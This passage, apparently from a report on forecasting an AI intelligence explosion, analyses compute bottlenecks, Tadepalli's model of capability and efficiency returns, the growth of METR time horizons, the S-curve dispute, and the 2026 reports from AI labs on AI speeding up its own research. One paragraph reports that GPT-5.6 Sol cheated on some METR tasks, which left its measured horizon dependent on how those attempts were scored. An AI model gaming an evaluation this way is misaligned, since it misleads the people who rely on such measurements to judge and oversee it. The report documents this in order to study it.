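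Their other estimate of σ is −0.10. Here they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Those models have grown so fast that a full-sized experiment has become more expensive compared with wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

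Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but it fell to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

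Forethought's report offers two ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and researchers may be able to learn what they need from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing. Whitfill and Wu reply to the first point that more efficient software also lets companies train larger leading models, so the number of full-sized experiments stays the same. Small experiments are more promising, but only if AI keeps getting better at drawing conclusions from them. If that ability stayed fixed, however good it was, it would raise the number of useful experiments once and leave the bottleneck in place.

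A bottleneck can rule out an explosion and still allow a large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A decade's progress would then take four months, although progress would slow as ideas became harder to find. The limit is very sensitive to σ. When σ is 0.5, the same formula allows only a doubling of speed if thinking and computing start out equally important.

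### Why many weak researchers do not equal one strong one

Most of these calculations treat doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to a certain improvement in their quality, so enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. It implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

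Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets from each unit of computing on the tasks it can do. A thousand more copies of a system would write code faster, but they would not help choose a research direction if no copy could do that.

If efficiency improves much faster than capability, people become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, even unlimited computing raises research output only about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90% of them. The share of tasks that only people can do must therefore shrink quickly for progress to keep accelerating.

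If capability improves without efficiency, the number of AI researchers stops growing. The same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less of their time. Research output cannot exceed what the people and the existing AI researchers could produce together, and ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress, and the slower one determines whether growth accelerates.

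Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

In the second formula, σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value from an existing model of AI and the economy, because nobody has measured it for AI research.

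For efficiency, he divides its continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year by the 0.86 rate for research staff, which gives returns of 1.07. Doubling research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing. The 0.92 is a weighted average of the four conflicting estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. The result is sensitive to the other half. Dropping the lowest of the four estimates would raise the returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

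His central estimate for capability returns is 3.45. He derives it from the growth in METR's time horizons that comes from better software, and from the share of working time spent on longer tasks. But his estimate of how quickly that share falls as tasks get longer is based on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When he includes tasks of an hour or more, the same method gives a much slower decline, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4.

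Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range of plausible values:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which an intelligence explosion occurred. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of one, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and the data are too noisy and too dependent on the past to support a precise probability. Someone who gave more weight to the slowest estimate of efficiency growth would get a lower share from the same model. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest.

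The simulation results also depend on the model being right. It includes the computing needed to run AI researchers but not the computing needed for their experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied cannot occur, which makes an explosion more likely. Two other assumptions make an explosion less likely. The model treats AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions as merely more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. It also assumes that AI never takes over every research task.

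A firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely constraint, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Only the companies have the data needed to measure that rate in the leading models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report that rate, along with how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

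## Applying the comparison to AI and human intelligence

The crossover formula needs a level and a growth rate for each side. For AI, the longest record in a usable unit is METR's time horizon, which goes back to 2019 and is measured in hours of human work. Nobody keeps such a record for people, and the "human rate" could mean the rate for one brain, for all researchers, or for all researchers with AI's help.

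### How fast time horizons are growing

Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon for METR, used 170 tasks, from small programming chores to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. They found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. In January 2026 METR repeated the analysis with 228 tasks, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The doubling time depends on where the trend starts:

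| Trend fitted to models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | Mid-2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | Autumn 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | Early 2027 |

The last column extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A month here means 167 working hours.

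The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which means growth of 4.6 times a year, compared with 6.9 on the new tasks. The GPT-4 of November 2023 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on the old tasks and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, 16 times as long. On the new tasks, the same models had horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 59. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human timings barely affect the doubling time, but changing the tasks shortened it by a fifth. The new set also has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

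Measurements became less reliable as the best systems approached the 16-hour limit of those tasks. After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," according to Understanding AI. Comments on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster trend, say another sign of noise is that the horizon at 50% success had grown faster than the horizon at 80%, though the two had always moved together before.

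By the summer, the result could depend on a single scoring rule. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the tasks. eWeek (2026) reported that its horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. At one doubling every 131 days, the difference equals about 20 months of progress. An employer would count cheating as failure, but the lower figure may understate what the model could have done without cheating.

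METR raised the limit in November by adding longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's report on the update put the best systems at about a working week, 7.5 times as long as Opus 4.5 about a year earlier. That is one doubling roughly every four months. The two figures come from different tasks, so the close agreement with the 131-day trend may be partly luck.

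The trend also does not cover every kind of thinking. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast for human intelligence as a whole therefore needs evidence from work that is hard to grade, and there is much less of that evidence.

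### The dispute over the curve's shape

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same record fits an S-curve. They used 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and their curve stopped getting steeper on 6 June 2025. Progress might therefore already have begun to level off.

Short records fit both an exponential and an S-curve because the two stay close at first. When the standard S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, an exponential with the same start is only 11% higher. At 25% of the ceiling the exponential is a third higher, and at the turning point, halfway to the ceiling, it is twice as high. METR's readings can be wrong by a factor of two, so nobody can reliably tell the curves apart before the turning point. Afterwards they separate quickly. If the horizon at first doubles every 131 days, the S-curve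 takes 208 days to rise from half its ceiling to three-quarters, and by then the exponential is four times as high.

METR rejects S-curves for a related reason. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, a small change in the measurements can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

Ge and colleagues also measured the fit in a way that favours their curve. They compared squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. A 20% error on a 170-minute horizon adds more than 1,100 to their total, while predicting 8 minutes for a 4-minute horizon adds only 16, so the last few models largely determine the result. Their S-curve is typically off by about five minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. But METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that comes within five minutes of such uncertain estimates is probably fitting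 some of the noise.

Later models provide a better test. In the readings that Ge and colleagues used, the best systems of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes. If that was the turning point, the ceiling should be about 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was already well above that ceiling, although its confidence interval extended below 200 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Cotra reported that even the bottom of the interval was 5.3 hours, or about 320 minutes. The S-curve with a turning point in June 2025 was therefore shown to be wrong within eight months.

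Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which this test does not rule out. In it, a system's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps. Gains from a new technique take over as gains from the old one level off, so the whole record looks exponential, but only while people keep finding new techniques. Ge and colleagues estimated that basic models passed their turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. By the arithmetic above, readings are unlikely to reveal a turning point in June 2026 before early 2027.

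They do not claim to have refuted METR, and they say the data alone cannot rule out either shape. A series of S-curves can last a long time, as when chip makers kept exponential growth going for decades by replacing one technique with another. But their second model implies that forecasters should judge whether growth will last by the supply of new techniques, since the past curve would be equally smooth either way.

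### Growth that money buys and growth that feeds itself

A steady exponential also leaves open what is causing it. Genewein and colleagues' figures for effective compute allow a rough division. The three yearly factors multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms:

| Source | Yearly factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 2.5 | 38% |
| Cheaper computing | 1.5 | 17% |
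| Better software | 3 | 45% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give slightly different numbers. The computing used for the largest training runs has grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, which makes software's share 42%. They then add improvements made after the main training, such as better tools and prompts, which Anthropic informally estimates are worth another factor of three a year. This raises software's share to 59%. The estimate of computing growth is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for 2022 to 2024.

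Spending is the largest factor in the table that people could choose to stop increasing. If it keeps growing 2.5 times a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $98 billion in five years. If spending levelled off and the other two factors continued, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year instead of 11. If time horizons slowed in the same proportion, a doubling that now takes 131 days would take about 211, slightly slower than the trend since 2019.

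Software's share also includes growth that doesn't feed itself. Companies buy some of it by hiring, and one of the analyses Tadepalli uses found that many of the gains credited to algorithms depend on plentiful computing power. The feedback an intelligence explosion needs is the part of software progress that would disappear if researchers had to work with last year's models.

Revenue creates a second loop. Better models bring in more customers, whose payments buy more computers for training the next models. This growth compounds and may continue for years, but its speed is limited by how quickly people find uses for AI and builders put up data centres. Rapidly rising revenue at an AI company is therefore good evidence for this slower loop but weak evidence for the faster one.

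### Comparing AI's research effort with people's

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. They expect this gap in growth rates to last until AI matches people and beyond. Once AI's labour rivals the human total, the combined total's growth rate should jump from the human rate towards AI's. They think this would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

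The phrase "500 times faster" compares two annual growth percentages. If human effort grows by 5% a year, 500 times that rate is 2,500% a year, or 26-fold growth. The same growth rates give doubling times of about two and a half months for AI and 14 years for people, a ratio of 67. The ratio of doubling times is the better guide to a crossover because the formula uses logarithms.

At such speeds, the human rate hardly matters. If AI starts at 1% of the human total and grows 26-fold a year, it draws level in about 17 months, and setting human growth to zero would bring the date forward by only a week or so. The starting level matters more, though less than AI's own growth rate:

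| AI's research effort today, as a share of people's | Years to parity at 26-fold growth | At 5-fold growth | At 2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.01% | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14 |
| 0.0001% | 4.3 | 8.9 | 21 |

All three rows assume that AI's starting share can be given as a single number, but that number depends on the unit of labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse count AI's labour as growing when models become more capable, when a given model becomes cheaper to run, and when companies install more computers. Combining these requires an exchange rate between better work and more work. Tadepalli's objection to swapping many weak researchers for one strong one applies fully here, because much of the 26-fold growth comes from running more copies at lower cost.

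Existing figures suggest that the quantity of labour is no longer the main constraint. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, more than twice UNESCO's 2018 count of about 9 million full-time researchers worldwide. If only the amount of text mattered, one company would already have overtaken human science. It has not, because AI cannot do some steps of research, and running more copies does not change that. AI's starting level on those steps is zero, so the crossover formula gives no date for them.

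The comparison is more convincing for a single kind of work that AI already does well. When systems can do a task reliably, companies can multiply the amount of that work many times in a year, faster than any programme could train people to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an uneven speed-up, with mathematics and computer science gaining more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. The AI and human totals would then cross at very different times in different fields.

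### When each system raises the other

The crossover formula treats the two growth rates as independent, which was roughly true of disk drives but is much less true of AI. People design AI, pay for it and write most of what it learns from, and AI in turn helps people do more. A researcher who uses AI belongs to the established system, so some of AI's progress also raises the level it has to reach.

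A made-up example shows how far this can mislead a forecaster. Suppose people's output starts at 100 and AI's at 1. Each year, AI's output rises by 20% of people's output because people build AI, and people's output rises by 40% of AI's output because people use it. In a second version, AI also improves itself, which raises its output by a further 30% each year.

| Year | AI, built only by people | People | AI, also improving itself | People |
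|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 21 | 100 | 21 | 100 |
| 2 | 41 | 109 | 48 | 109 |
| 4 | 88 | 150 | 135 | 162 |
| 6 | 155 | 233 | 313 | 298 |

The two versions of the model differ only in whether AI improves itself, and after one year they are almost identical. In that year, AI's output grows 21-fold and people's grows by 0.4%. From those rates, the crossover formula predicts that AI will overtake people in a year and a half. In the first version, AI never overtakes people, because each side's growth comes to depend on the other's. Both growth rates settle at about 28% a year, and AI's output levels off at 71% of people's. In the second version, AI overtakes people in the sixth year and ends up about 17% ahead.

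The example leaves out a good deal, including people's own progress without AI. But it shows why we can infer so little from a high growth rate from a small base when the established system supplies the growth. It also shows that "AI overtakes people" can mean two things, because AI working alone may pass people working alone many years before it passes people who use AI. Garry Kasparov wrote that in a 2005 tournament, the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. Unaided champions had begun losing to computers eight years earlier.

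AI can also add to both sides of the comparison, because it helps human researchers. Suppose AI starts at 1% of human research effort and grows 26-fold a year, but also makes every researcher ten times as productive over the next two years. Parity then takes about 26 months, instead of 17 without that boost. A forecaster who ignores this help will date the crossover too early, but one who counts it as human progress may not notice that people no longer contribute much of their own.

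Investors, voters and AI companies can also slow AI's growth by reducing the money and computing power that go into it. Makers of 8-inch drives, by contrast, could not stop Seagate's customers from paying for better small drives. AI's growth rate is therefore partly a matter of choice, as long as the people choosing remain in control.

### What the laboratories reported in autumn 2026

Only AI companies can closely observe how much AI helps to build AI, and three of them published figures on this within a few months of each other.

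In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. The estimate doesn't directly measure how fast the work got done or whether it was worth doing.

Extrapolating a share like this is risky. Applying Fisher and Pry's formula to a rise from 1% to 26% in six months gives October 2026 as the date by which Claude leads half the work. A straight line gives February 2027. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated Anthropic's data to project that Claude would lead the research in mid-2027, and thought near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. None of these methods accounts for the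 fact that the first quarter of the work was probably also the easiest to hand over.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), however, Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

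A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His remark need not conflict with the October report. Because ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep its index rising steadily, and AI may now be supplying the extra effort. But the October report contained measurements, while the November remark was an opinion given in an interview, so the report deserves more weight until the company publishes newer measurements.

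In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October without help, compared with 23% in March. The task lengths are how long a person would take. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, so OpenAI's extra productivity also comes from spending on AI.

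Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which implies a time horizon of about three hours. In METR's November tests, the best systems had a horizon of about a working week. Naam found an even larger gap at 80% success, and reports that the gap widened between June and October because the internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark trend. His comparison is a strong reason not to equate benchmark hours with hours of office work, but it is weaker evidence of slow progress, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, people give them harder work of the same length, which holds the success rate down.

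| Company | What it reported | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of research and development | Who directs the work |
| Google DeepMind | Steady internal index | How fast the models improve |
| OpenAI | Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks | How often AI succeeds at what people give it |

Google DeepMind's number is a rate of progress, while the other two measure automation, so all three reports could be accurate even if every company were in the same position.

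### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress followed in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's pooled index, they estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

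The index's arbitrary zero and units don't affect a ratio of two slopes, but the ratio depends on whether a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down, which nobody can check independently. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because other companies tune theirs more closely to the tests.

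The record is also short enough that more than one explanation fits it. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump in early 2026, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. Including the company's unreleased models makes that hard to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit well. The difference matters for forecasting because a steeper slope keeps widening the lead over the old trend, while a jump raises the level only once.

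Faster progress does not show that AI caused the speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

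Outsiders cannot test that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this statement gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low.

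The assessment is the most direct evidence so far that the loop is operating. Its result applies to well-specified tasks at one company over one year, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

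Total progress combines computing power and software, and AI researchers directly improve only the software. If software's share of the usual growth is s and computing power keeps growing as before, software must grow 1 + 1/s times as fast for the total growth rate to double. With a share of 45%, that is 3.2 times as fast, and with 59%, 2.7 times. Cotra settles on two to three times, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of the speedup.

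Software progress in turn needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing, labour must speed up by the square of the gain in software, so a gain of two to three times requires labour to speed up four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, with a wide margin either way. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

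Such self-reports are poor evidence. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much time the tools save them.

The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 26%. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none. If nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, people would have to do the other 74% about 7.4 times as fast. That is possible, since Claude also assists with work it doesn't lead, and METR found that replacing one Claude model with a newer one made people 1.8 times as fast on one research task. But most of the speed-up would have to come from the work that people still direct, which the 26% doesn't measure.

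The share of work that is automated does not by itself show how much faster a company has become. A company could go from 26% to 60% automated and gain little speed if the remaining 40% consisted of slow decisions or of experiments waiting for computers. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments were 0.5, unlimited AI labour would only double the speed of software progress, so Anthropic could have reached only the very bottom of the two- to threefold gain that Cotra's argument requires. If later measurements confirm that gain without extra computing for experiments, they will be evidence against the tightest version of the bottleneck.

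Automation can also increase the amount of work without increasing its value. When experiments become easier to set up, researchers run more that they would once have thought not worth the effort. AI writes most of the code at both Google and Anthropic, but Google reported a steady pace in October, while METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled.
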